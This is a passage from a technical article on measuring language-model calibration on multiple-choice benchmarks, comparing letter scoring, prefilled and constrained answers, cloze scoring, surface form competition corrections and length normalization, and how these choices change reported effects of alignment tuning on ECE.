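The error can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. If a model's confidence is always 0.60 and its accuracy is 0.80, its ECE is 0.20. A scorer that rejects a quarter of the correct answers lowers the measured accuracy to 0.60 and the measured ECE to zero.

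A milder version of this problem occurs when a study takes confidence from the first token but grades the written reply. Suppose Gemma-7B-Instruct's first-token confidence averaged 0.50 (an invented figure). The model would be overconfident by 0.20 on average if graded on its first-token answers, but underconfident by 0.01 if graded on its written answers.

Evaluators must also decide how to score replies with no recognizable answer. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, count them as wrong and assume a confidence of 1 wherever they can't extract one. This is defensible, since the user gets nothing usable, but it can raise ECE considerably. If 5% of replies are like this and the rest are perfectly calibrated, ECE is 0.05, whereas dropping those replies would give an ECE of zero.

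The step-by-step prompt also affects the comparison of raw and label-normalized ECE. Karmakar and Chatterjee took both confidences from the first token, and they acknowledge that neither is the probability of the answer line the model writes after reasoning. For two of their five datasets, the "changed output format" results therefore measure confidence before the model has done any reasoning.

### What each remedy measures

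An evaluator can bring the letter and the reading position together by writing the start of the reply for the model, by restricting the next token to the letters, or by waiting until the model reaches its answer. Let x be the prompt, ℓ a letter, s a phrase such as "The answer is", and r the reasoning that the model wrote. The corresponding probabilities are

prefilled: P(ℓ | x, s)

constrained: P(ℓ | x, next token ∈ L)

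read at the end: P(ℓ | x, r)

Prefilling gives the chance of each letter once the reply has begun with s, which the model might seldom write unprompted. Constraining the first token gives label-normalized confidence at the original position. Neither includes any benefit from reasoning. Reading at the end does, but only for the one chain of reasoning that happened to come out. The overall chance that the model ends on ℓ is an average over every chain it could have written:

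P(final answer ℓ | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(ℓ | x, r)

Suppose 70% of a model's chains of reasoning about the nitrogen question conclude "B" and 30% conclude "A", and the model then assigns probability 0.99 to the letter it reached. An evaluator who reads the probability of the final letter will see 0.99 every time, even when the answer is "A". The model's overall probability of ending on "B" is about 0.70, which the evaluator could estimate only by sampling many replies.

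### Prefilled answers

Cappelletti and colleagues placed "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" at the start of the assistant's reply. Across 14 benchmarks, the average gain in accuracy ranged from 1.8 points for Ministral-8B to 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B. Adding a request to the prompt for nothing but the letter helped less reliably. They measured calibration with adaptive calibration error, a relative of ECE whose bins adapt to the data. The MMLU results for four models were:

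| Model | First tokens that are letters, before | After | Calibration error, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 0.206 | 0.129 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 0.246 | 0.213 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 0.187 | 0.167 |

Calibration error fell for every model, but not in proportion to the change in first tokens. Accuracy also rose, from 63.1% to 68.4% for Llama. Higher accuracy lowers an overconfident model's calibration error even if its confidence stays the same, so part of the drop may not come from better probabilities.

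The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size, because some of the other figures are hard to reconcile with the accuracies. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Llama's calibration error before prefilling was 0.444, at an accuracy of 71.2%. Overconfidence alone could produce an error of at most 1 − 0.712 = 0.288, so Llama would have to be heavily underconfident on many questions.

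*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that prefilling can repair, in which the model starts to do a different task. The prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers who had seen only a short note about the passage would get the question right, and allowed only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as replies. In a test on Qwen3-4B, the most probable next token was an answer letter on 118 of 120 prompts, because the model started by answering the quoted question. The five numbers had a median total probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, but rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 still produced a well-formed forecast.

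The forecasts ranked cases no better than guessing, with an average AUC of 0.493 across three Qwen3 models. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", AUC rose to 0.615 and the Brier score improved from 0.475 to 0.254. The forecasts then ranked cases somewhat better than chance, but their Brier score was still no better than the 0.250 from always forecasting 0.5.

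### Constrained answers

Constraining the output guarantees a letter, but it doesn't correct a probability read at the wrong position. The forecasts above failed even though they were already restricted to the five numbers. Yet Guo and colleagues found that the same division worked well for P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues that shows a model a proposed answer and asks whether it is true. The widely used library lm-polygraph reads the raw probability of "True", although its prompt labels the choices (A) and (B) and the Qwen3 models usually began their responses with a letter or one of those labels. On TriviaQA questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸.

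| Score | AUC on MMLU | AUC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of "True" | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" divided by "True" plus "False" | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| (A) against (B), after a prefilled phrase | 0.632 | 0.868 |

Simple division repaired the score as well as prefilling did, even though the label mass was so low that most evaluators would have discarded the score. A very low label mass is therefore a reason to check a score against correct answers, but it doesn't show whether the score is useful. These AUC figures measure ranking, not calibration.

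Cook and Song made a broader comparison, using eleven open models and five text-classification datasets. Confidence from constrained decoding had an average AUC of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for confidence that the models stated in words or that the researchers estimated by sampling. Confidence stated on a five-step verbal scale had the best calibration overall, but it was significantly worse at separating right from wrong answers. Cook and Song also warn that constraints can distort a model's output distribution.

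### Reading the letter after the reasoning

Reading the token at the end gives the model's final answer, but its probability tends to be close to 1 for the reason in the nitrogen example. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that final-answer probabilities are heavily saturated after long reasoning. For Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen reasoning model, the study therefore interrupts the reasoning on some datasets after 95% of its length, prompts for a one-token answer and reads the option probabilities there. This measures the model's confidence shortly before it finishes reasoning, and the 95% mark is another setting that evaluators have to report.

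*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that confidence based on token probabilities stayed above 0.8 whether or not the answer was right, and that expected calibration error (ECE) grew at later reasoning steps. However, the study judged every step by whether the final answer was correct, which is a poor test of the early steps. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) obtained no usable token probabilities from some reasoning models (DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's o3), so this kind of confidence could not be calculated for them.

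*Mind the Gap* compares Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, on MMLU with and without step-by-step reasoning, with no tuning between the two runs. Without reasoning, the model answered 63.9% of questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.005. With reasoning, accuracy rose to 70.1%, but confidence became less reliable, with ECE rising to 0.038.

### The space before the letter

Even when the answer is certain to come next, the evaluator has to decide which token represents it. Llama 3.1 has two tokens for the letter in "Answer: D". Token 35 is "D" alone, and token 423 is "D" with the space before it. The evaluator can end the prompt with the space and read token 35, or end it with the colon and read token 423, and the text looks the same either way.

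Reading the bare "D" matches the answer to the list of options, which contains the same token. The version with the space is closer to ordinary text, because it is what the tokenizer produces for the finished line. Research papers and evaluation software use both conventions, and *Mind the Gap* counts the two 2024 mismatch studies among those that put the space in the prompt.

In the paper's tests of 15 models, reading the answer letter together with the space before it raised every model's MMLU accuracy, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, and changed the top-scoring model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. The largest shift on any dataset was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper's text reports this shift on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, but the detailed results show a gap of that size on TruthfulQA (63.3% to 75.0%). On MMLU, the four instruction-tuned models gained at most 1.5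 points, so the space is unlikely to explain much of the 8-point and 20-point gaps between first-token and text accuracy in the older models.

ECE fell for 12 of the 15 models. The four families with both a base and a tuned version show where the change occurred:

| Model | Base, "D" | Base, space + "D" | Tuned, "D" | Tuned, space + "D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.074 | 0.017 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
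| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.039 | 0.049 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.128 | 0.120 |

For the base version of Gemma 3 4B, ECE fell from 7.40 to 1.74 percentage points. The tuned version's ECE hardly changed, probably because its confidence is so polarized that either token gives nearly the same number.

The choice of token therefore changes how much tuning appears to worsen calibration. The tuned Gemma's ECE is 2.7 times the base model's with the bare letter and almost 12 times with the space. The bare letter, the less natural token, understates the difference because it makes the base model look worse. Neither ratio isolates the effect of tuning, because the tuned models also received role markers and a stricter instruction, with "Answer:" already written at the start of their reply.

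The effect on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B persisted across prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy, "D" | Accuracy, space + "D" | ECE, "D" | ECE, space + "D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% | 63.9% | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Letters in parentheses | 62.1% | 64.2% | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| Numbers as labels | 62.2% | 62.2% | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Space before each listed option | 61.9% | 63.3% | 0.019 | 0.007 |
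| Options before the question | 44.5% | 48.0% | 0.068 | 0.027 |
| Shuffled options, average | 61.5% | 63.4% | 0.030 | 0.006 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69.6% | 70.1% | 0.064 | 0.038 |

With five worked examples, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 65.8% when the space was part of the letter's token, and ECE with that token was 0.004. After step-by-step reasoning, the improvement in calibration was statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy no longer was. The row for numbers is a control because Llama's tokenizer always separates a space from the digit after it, so both conventions lead to the same final token and identical results.

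That property of digits can also give every option the same score. Guo and colleagues examined a prompt for rating texts that ends in a colon with no space, followed by a number from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, the five numbers had almost no probability as the next token. Adding a space before each number raised their apparent probability to 0.994, but all five then began with the same space token, so their first-token scores were identical. They recommend tokenizing each option as a continuation of the complete prompt and checking that the first tokens differ.

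## Probability of the option's text instead of its letter

An evaluator can avoid answer letters altogether and score the words of each option. In the most common version, cloze scoring, the prompt contains the nitrogen question and "Answer:" but no list of options. The evaluator appends "oxygen", "nitrogen", "argon" and "carbon dioxide" one at a time and computes the model's probability for each continuation. For an option y with tokens y₁ to yₙ, this is

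P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The option with the highest probability is the model's answer. To get a confidence, the evaluator divides by the total for all the options, as in label normalization:

text confidence in option i = P(yᵢ | x) / Σⱼ P(yⱼ | x)

Unlike letter scoring, cloze scoring leaves the options out of the prompt and doesn't require the model to identify one by its letter. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) includes a hybrid format that makes only one of these two changes.

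| Format | Options in the prompt | Text that the evaluator scores |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Yes, with letters | "B" |
| Hybrid | Yes, without letters | "nitrogen" |
| Cloze | No | "nitrogen" |

### Benchmarks and evaluation tools

Studies that use the same benchmark may score it in different formats. OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 use letters on MMLU, and so do Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses cloze scoring for MMLU, ARC, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA and WinoGrande. The stated reason is that base models usually need worked examples before they will answer with a letter. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) runs its benchmarks in both formats on 22 models.

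Much of this work relies on the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, which supports more than one format. For example, it contains two versions of *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in more than 100 languages. *Global PIQA* uses cloze scoring for base models and grades a written answer for tuned models, so differences between their scores may partly reflect the change in method.

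The best format also depends on model size. Qian and colleagues compared formats on Norwegian and Finnish tasks, using 13 base models with 2 billion parameters and three larger ones. They judged formats by whether scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked models consistently. Cloze scoring did better for the small models, but letters became increasingly competitive for the larger ones. These criteria measure how well a benchmark tracks training, so a format that meets them may still give poorly calibrated confidence.

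### Several wordings of one answer

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the main problem with scoring text, which is that different wordings of a good answer compete for probability. One of its examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water and offers "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub" or "A bathtub", which are good answers but not options. The probabilities of all possible wordings sum to 1, so any probability given to "Bathtub" is unavailable to "Whirlpool bath".

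Scoring the option's text can badly distort confidence when a model puts most of its probability on wordings that aren't among the options. Suppose a model gives 0.55 in total to the two bathtub wordings, which aren't options, 0.010 to "Whirlpool bath", 0.020 to "Puddle", 0.008 to "Cup" and 0.002 to "Coffee cup" (invented figures). The four options total 0.04, so dividing each by that total gives a confidence of 0.50 in "Puddle" and 0.25 in "Whirlpool bath". If the bathtub wordings are counted towards "Whirlpool bath", its share becomes 0.56 out of 0.59, or about 95%.

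Small changes in wording also matter. When GPT-3 had to say why a bar closed, the answer "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16, and "it was 3:30AM" had about −20. With natural logarithms, the second answer is about 55 times less probable, although it is equally good. Even the first has a probability of only about one in ten million. Raw confidence is therefore useless for answers of this kind, because it would be close to zero whether or not the model was right.

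### Dividing by the probability without the question

Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a short, generic prompt:

corrected score = P(y | question) / P(y | generic prompt)

For CommonsenseQA, the generic prompt is "? the answer is:". A rare phrase such as "Whirlpool bath" has a very low probability there, so dividing by it raises the score. Continuing the invented example:

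| Option | With the question | Generic prompt | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool bath | 0.010 | 0.00001 | 1,000 |
| Puddle | 0.020 | 0.0002 | 100 |
| Coffee cup | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 20 |
| Cup | 0.008 | 0.0008 | 10 |

"Whirlpool bath" now wins, because the question raised its probability by a factor of 1,000.

The researchers tested the correction on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Depending on the model, it gave the best accuracy, or tied for it, on 62.5% to 87% of the datasets. The results for the largest GPT-3 show how much depends on the benchmark:

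| Dataset | Text probability | Average log-probability per token | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

On HellaSwag, many wrong endings are strange sentences even without the context, so an ending's probability without the context is evidence about whether it is correct. The correction removes that evidence by dividing by this probability. On ARC-Easy, many correct answers are stock phrases, and the correction lowers their scores because they are common.

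The evidence that surface form competition explains the gains is weaker. To test this explanation, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, a set of cause-and-effect problems, so that the options became alternative prompts and the model scored the same text after each. This removes competition between wordings, so ordinary text scoring should have improved markedly if competition had been holding accuracy down. Across eight models, it improved by an average of only 0.7 percentage points, and for three of them it got worse. On the original questions, the correction gained an average of 2.9 points. The researchers attribute part of the difference to less natural phrasing in the reversed questions. They may be right, but then the test can't show that competition was the main cause.

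### Why the corrected score is not a confidence

A score of 1,000 is not a probability. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that turning such ratios into a proper distribution would mean summing them over every possible string. That would take far too much computation, and the result would be unreliable because models are poorly calibrated on very improbable text.

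An evaluator can instead add up the scores of the listed options only. The total in the example is 1,130, which gives "Whirlpool bath" a confidence of 1,000/1,130 = 0.88. By Bayes' rule, the corrected score is proportional to the probability of the question given the answer, so

normalized score for option i = P(question | yᵢ) / Σⱼ P(question | yⱼ)

This is the probability that option i is correct, assuming all the options were equally likely before anyone read the question. That assumption is reasonable for a multiple-choice test. But the formula also assumes that the model's probabilities for questions and answers form one consistent distribution, and next-token training doesn't guarantee this.

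The result also depends on the generic prompt. If a different prompt gave "Whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.00001, that option's corrected score would be 100 and its confidence 100/230 = 0.43, even though the model's probabilities after the actual question would be the same. An evaluator who wants to use the normalized score as confidence therefore has to check it against correct answers, and the accuracy gains above don't provide that check.

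### More probability on the options

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how much competition there could be. They add up the probabilities of all the options' texts, which gives the counterpart of label mass. Other wordings can have at most what is left over, so competition can't change the model's answer if

1 − total probability on the options < P(top option) − P(second option)

In the example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "whirlpool bath" would still be the more probable answer, by 0.55 to 0.45. Dividing by the total gives a confidence of 0.55/0.90 = 0.61, but counting synonyms could put it anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. Competition between synonyms can therefore affect ECE on questions where it can't affect accuracy.

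The simplest way to reduce competition is to list the options in the prompt. The researchers tried this on six older models, three of them base models (OPT 30B and two sizes of GPT-3) and three tuned (FLAN-T5 XXL and two tuned versions of GPT-3). The prompt contained the question alone, the question with a plain list of options, or the question with lettered options. With one worked example and lettered options, all six models put nearly 100% of their probability on the letters.

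Accuracy did not always rise with the probability on the options. Curie (the smaller GPT-3 model) and OPT 30B were most accurate when given the question alone, where they put the least probability on the options. The larger GPT-3 base model and one of its tuned versions had about the same accuracy in all three formats, while FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 did well only when the prompt included the options. On MMLU, the rank correlation between the probability on the options and accuracy was −0.84 for both curie and OPT 30B, 1.00 for FLAN-T5, and 0.98 for text-davinci-003.

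Accuracy depends on how the options rank by probability, and their total probability can rise without changing that ranking. If listing the options in the bath example multiplied all four probabilities by 24, their total would rise from 0.04 to 0.96, but "Puddle" would still win with the same text confidence of 0.50. Wiegreffe and colleagues found something similar when they built up the MMLU prompt piece by piece. Showing the options without the question raised their total probability from zero to 67% on average but changed accuracy by only about 6 points. Adding the question then raised the total by about 3 points and accuracy by about 12.

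The correction for competition always improved accuracy when the prompt did not list the options, but it generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest models. The researchers recommend cloze scoring with the correction for base models, and lettered options without the correction for tuned models. This is sensible advice for getting the highest accuracy from each model, but poor advice for measuring how tuning affects calibration, because the evaluator would change the method along with the model.

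### Seven model pairs under three extraction methods

*Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (Oh and Hwang, 2024) compares base and tuned versions of OLMo-7B, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B, using the same extraction method for both versions, and then repeats the comparison with other methods. The tasks were ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MedMCQA (medical exam questions), MMLU and PIQA, with no worked examples in the prompts. Oh and Hwang ran all the tasks in the LM Evaluation Harness and wrote prompts with lettered options for those that score the option's text by default.

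They extracted confidence in three ways:

- Summed continuation: add up the scores of all the tokens in an option's text. With log-probabilities, this is ordinary cloze scoring.
- Minimum token: use only the lowest-scoring token in the option's text.
- Letter: use the score of the option's capital letter.

The paper introduces its own minimum-token method because options often share most of their content, as in an MMLU question whose options are 2.2×10¹¹ kg, 2.2×10¹⁴ kg, 2.2×10¹⁶ kg and 2.2×10²⁰ kg. The method is meant to emphasize the differences, but the sum already does this, because the opening "2.2×10" has the same probability in every option and cancels when the evaluator divides by the total. Taking the minimum can even hide the differences. Suppose the first "2" has a probability of 0.05 and every later token has at least 0.10. The minimum is then 0.05 for all four options, so each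 gets a confidence of 0.25, even if the model gives one exponent a much higher probability than the others.

Oh and Hwang also used two metrics, ECE and static calibration error (SCE). SCE covers every option and calculates the gaps separately for each class. With K classes and N questions, its standard form is

SCE = (1/K) Σₖ Σ_b (n_bk / N) · |acc(b, k) − conf(b, k)|

where n_bk is the number of questions on which the confidence in class k falls in bin b. In a multiple-choice test the class is the option's position, such as A or B. Suppose a test has two options, and a model always gives its top answer 0.70. When that answer is A it is right 60% of the time, and when it is B it is right 80% of the time. If each is the top answer on half the questions, the errors cancel and ECE is zero, but SCE is 0.10.

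| Extraction method | Metric | Effect of tuning on calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Summed continuation | ECE | Lower in some cases, including OLMo-7B and Qwen2-72B on HellaSwag and Llama-3-8B on MMLU humanities |
| Summed continuation | SCE | Higher or almost unchanged in those same cases |
| Minimum token | SCE | Lower for Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag (−1.25%) and PIQA (−2.67%), and for Mistral-7B on the same two (−6.08% and −6.28%) |
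| Letter | SCE | Higher for every model on every task |

Tuning raised the error in all 42 combinations in the letter results, counting the humanities and science parts of MMLU separately. The ranking of the models by percentage increase was also stable across tasks. OLMo-7B always had the largest increase and Qwen2-72B the smallest, with only small changes of order in between. Oh and Hwang attribute this to differences in the data and algorithms that developers used for tuning.

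These changes are percentages of the base model's error, so the ranking partly reflects how well calibrated each base model was. For example, GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074, an increase of 957%, but the same absolute rise from 0.080 would be an increase of 84%. The small decreases are also uncertain, because the paper gives no confidence intervals. If a base model's SCE were 0.10, a 6% drop would be only 0.006.

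### Is letter scoring the stricter test?

Oh and Hwang conclude that tuning consistently harms calibration when options are scored by letter and calibration is measured with SCE. They call these conditions stricter, arguing that letters remove the overlap between options and that SCE accounts for the confidence in every option.

The argument about SCE is partly right. For the same predictions and bins, SCE can't be lower than an ECE that pools all the options, since pooling lets errors in different positions cancel. But it can be lower than an ECE that counts only top answers, and is half as large for a completely polarized model with four options. SCE suits letter scoring better than cloze scoring. In letter scoring, the prompt lists the options, so the model may favor one position, and SCE can detect that. Cloze prompts don't list the options, so splitting the results by position mainly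 adds noise.

The case for letters is weaker. Letter scoring would be a stricter test of the same ability only if any model that passed it would also pass cloze scoring, but it is harder in one way and easier in another. It is harder because the model has to connect a letter to the option beside it. Guo and colleagues recount an experiment by Robinson and colleagues in which GPT-3 gave "A" the highest probability both before and after the options were reordered. A model like that may know the answer but be unable to express it as a letter. Letter scoring is easier because the model sees the options, so it can compare them and doesn't have to guess their wording.

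In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested eight tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and found that the two methods can give very different results. On ARC-Easy, switching from cloze scoring to letters made four models more accurate but reduced three others to chance. On ambiguous questions from BBQ, a test of social bias where the correct answer is "unknown", Llama-3.2-1B chose that answer 0.6% of the time with cloze scoring and 47.8% of the time with letters.

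They also measured the effect of quantizing the models, which means storing them with fewer bits per number. Both methods were applied to the same quantized models, but across 64 comparisons, the changes in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of only 0.10. Measurement noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.77. For SmolLM2-1.7B on HaluEval, where a model must prefer a correct answer to a made-up one, 4-bit quantization raised accuracy by 9.8 points with length-normalized cloze scoring and lowered it by 13.6 points with letters. Averaging the letter results over different orders of the options did not bring the methods into agreement, so a preference for certain positions can't fully explain the difference.

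Tuning is a different kind of change, and these models are far smaller than current chat models, but the result is still evidence against treating letter scoring as a stricter version of cloze scoring. If one change to a model can have unrelated effects on the two, tuning could harm the calibration of letter choices in every model without also harming the calibration of the answers' text probabilities. Tuning could plausibly sharpen letter choices in particular, because instruction data often contains lists of options. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that their lettered prompt resembles the format FLAN's developers used for evaluation, and that their plain-list prompt resembles some of FLAN-T5's training data.

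The letter result is still real. Software often reads the letter, and a tuned model that gives the wrong letter a probability of 0.99 is overconfident in a way that matters to its users. But Oh and Hwang's results support the narrower claim that tuning worsens the calibration of letter choices. The hybrid format would help explain why. If tuning raised calibration error as much in that format as with letters, the cause could not be the skill of matching letters to options.

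### Calibration in more recent models

Abbas and colleagues compare accuracy under both formats but report ECE only for cloze scoring. Quantization mostly had small effects on ECE. Of the 80 changes, 11 were distinguishable from noise, and six of those were improvements.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) reports ECE for base and tuned versions of three models on three benchmarks, using scores from the LM Evaluation Harness.

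| Model | ARC-Easy, base → tuned | MMLU, base → tuned | CommonsenseQA, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.069 → 0.113 | 0.044 → 0.213 | 0.016 → 0.127 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.084 → 0.102 | 0.012 → 0.223 | 0.051 → 0.152 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.080 → 0.085 | 0.005 → 0.059 | 0.077 → 0.115 |

The paper does not state whether it scored letters or text on each benchmark, but its results suggest letters on MMLU and text on ARC-Easy. On MMLU, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 64.1% and an ECE of 0.005, nearly the same as *Mind the Gap* found with letters (63.9% and 0.005). On ARC-Easy, the tuned Qwen2.5-7B had an accuracy of 81.6%. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured about 90% for the tuned Qwen-2.5-7B with letters on ARC-Challenge, even though ARC-Challenge contains the harder questions from the same source.

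If so, tuning raised ECE by 0.005 to 0.044 with text on ARC-Easy and by 0.054 to 0.211 with letters on MMLU. Part of that difference comes from ARC-Easy's easier questions, because an overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate, which for the tuned models was 17% to 18% on ARC-Easy and 28% to 40% on MMLU. Much of the rest comes from the three base models, which all had a higher ECE on ARC-Easy than on MMLU, leaving less room for tuning to raise it.

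Tuning also made every model more certain on every benchmark, as measured by the entropy of its confidence over the options. On a scale where 1 means that all options are equally likely, entropy for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.235 to 0.127 on ARC-Easy and from 0.430 to 0.131 on MMLU. If ARC-Easy did use text scoring, tuning increases certainty with both text and letter scoring, though the increase is larger with letters for all three models. Running both formats on the same questions would separate the effect of the scoring from that of the benchmark.

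## Length normalization and answers of several tokens

When an evaluator scores words instead of letters, each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1. If a model gave every token a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer would have a probability of 0.81 and a ten-token answer 0.35.

Suppose a model answers the nitrogen question without seeing the options. "Nitrogen" is a single token with a probability of 0.10. "Carbon dioxide" is two tokens. "Carbon" has a probability of 0.05, and "dioxide" has a probability of 0.98 after "Carbon", so the full answer has a probability of 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049, about half that of "Nitrogen". The most common length correction ranks "Carbon dioxide" first instead.

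### Four scoring rules

Let a text have c characters and n tokens, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each given the tokens before it. The usual scores are

summed log-probability = Σᵢ log pᵢ

mean per token = (1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ

mean per character = (1/c) Σᵢ log pᵢ

minimum token = minᵢ log pᵢ

Exponentiating the first gives the product again, and exponentiating the second gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n). The table shows all four scores after exponentiating, along with confidence computed over only these two options to keep the example short.

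| Rule | Nitrogen | Carbon dioxide | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.100 | 0.049 | Nitrogen | 0.67 |
| Mean per token | 0.100 | 0.221 | Carbon dioxide | 0.69 |
| Mean per character | 0.750 | 0.806 | Carbon dioxide | 0.52 |
| Minimum token | 0.100 | 0.050 | Nitrogen | 0.67 |

Summing token log-probabilities counts a longer text's lower probability against it. This is right if the evaluator wants the probability of that exact wording.

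The mean per token assumes that every token lowers the score by about the same amount. It also depends on the tokenizer. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) reports that the topic labels in the 20 Newsgroups dataset average 2.75 tokens with Llama 3.1 and 3.10 with Mistral 7B, so the correction for the same words differs between the two models.

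Counting characters removes that dependence, but it assumes that a phrase of 14 characters should have a log-probability nearly twice as negative as that of a word of eight. Counting bytes gives the same result for plain English but can give quite different results in other languages, because the standard encoding uses two bytes for an accented letter and usually three for a Chinese character. The minimum-token rule, which Oh and Hwang introduced, assumes that the least probable token alone should determine the score.

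In the example, the mean per token picks the wrong gas because it gives "dioxide" the same weight as "Carbon". The token "dioxide" is almost certain after "Carbon", so it contains hardly any information about which gas is most abundant. *LBR* (2026), a paper on using language models to recommend products and other items, criticizes existing length corrections for typically assuming that all tokens are equally informative. In its setting, the model can write only the names of items in a catalogue, so some tokens narrow the choice much more than others.

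An evaluator can apply the same restriction to a multiple-choice question by allowing, at each step, only tokens that continue one of the options. "Nitrogen" then gets 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05) = 0.67, and "dioxide" gets a probability of 1, so the extra token doesn't lower the probability of "Carbon dioxide". But the restriction hides uncertainty about the later tokens. If the model gave "dioxide" and "monoxide" 0.49 each, the product for "Carbon dioxide" would fall to 0.0245 and the ordinary text confidence in nitrogen would rise to 0.80, while the restricted version would still give 0.67.

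### Why a geometric mean is not a probability

The geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities can rise as the answer gets longer, so it isn't the probability of any event. Every reply that starts with "Carbon dioxide" also starts with "Carbon", so the longer text can't be more probable than the shorter one. Yet the geometric mean is 0.05 for "Carbon", 0.22 for "Carbon dioxide", and 0.36 if the model then adds "gas" with a probability of 0.99.

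Length-normalized probabilities don't generally sum to 1 across the possible answers. If a model chooses among ten equally likely first tokens and then among ten equally likely second tokens, each of the 100 possible answers has a probability of 0.01. The geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities is 0.10, so the 100 geometric means add up to 10.

This can create miscalibration in a reliability diagram where the model has none. Take three equally large groups of answers whose products are perfectly calibrated:

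| Tokens in the answer | Product | Accuracy | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.50 |

With the geometric mean as confidence, all three groups fall in the same bin, where the average accuracy is 0.29. The diagram then shows overconfidence of 0.21, which would change with the mix of answer lengths in the test.

Dividing each option's geometric mean by the total over the options gives confidences that sum to 1. Length normalization still changes these confidences when the options are equally long, even though it can't change which option scores highest. Suppose two options each have three tokens and 15 characters, and their token probabilities multiply to 0.008 and 0.001. The confidence in the first option is 0.89 with the product, 0.67 with the mean per token (0.2 against 0.1) and 0.53 with the mean per character.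 The mean per token divides each option's log-probability by 3, which flattens the distribution over the options exactly as a temperature of 3 would.

Length normalization can make an overconfident tuned model look better calibrated, and a well-calibrated base model look underconfident, without changing any answers. A study that reports ECE from text scores needs to state which rule it used to compute confidence, even if every rule gives the same accuracy.

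### Label length bias

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested the product and the geometric mean on text classification, where the options are category names. On questions from Yahoo, with no worked examples in the prompt, using the product led Llama 3.1 8B to predict short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. The geometric mean spread the predictions more evenly across label lengths, but the model then predicted "Business & Finance" too often, because "Finance" is nearly certain after "Business &". The researchers call this inconsistent treatment of labels of different lengths "label length bias".

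They propose correcting the geometric mean for each label by dividing it by a baseline for the same label. To get the baseline, they replace the input with text that has no content, such as an empty string, "N/A" or "Lorem ipsum", and average over five such inputs. The table gives macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts every class equally, with five worked examples. The classification columns average eight datasets, and the question columns average three multiple-choice tests with the options left out of the prompt.

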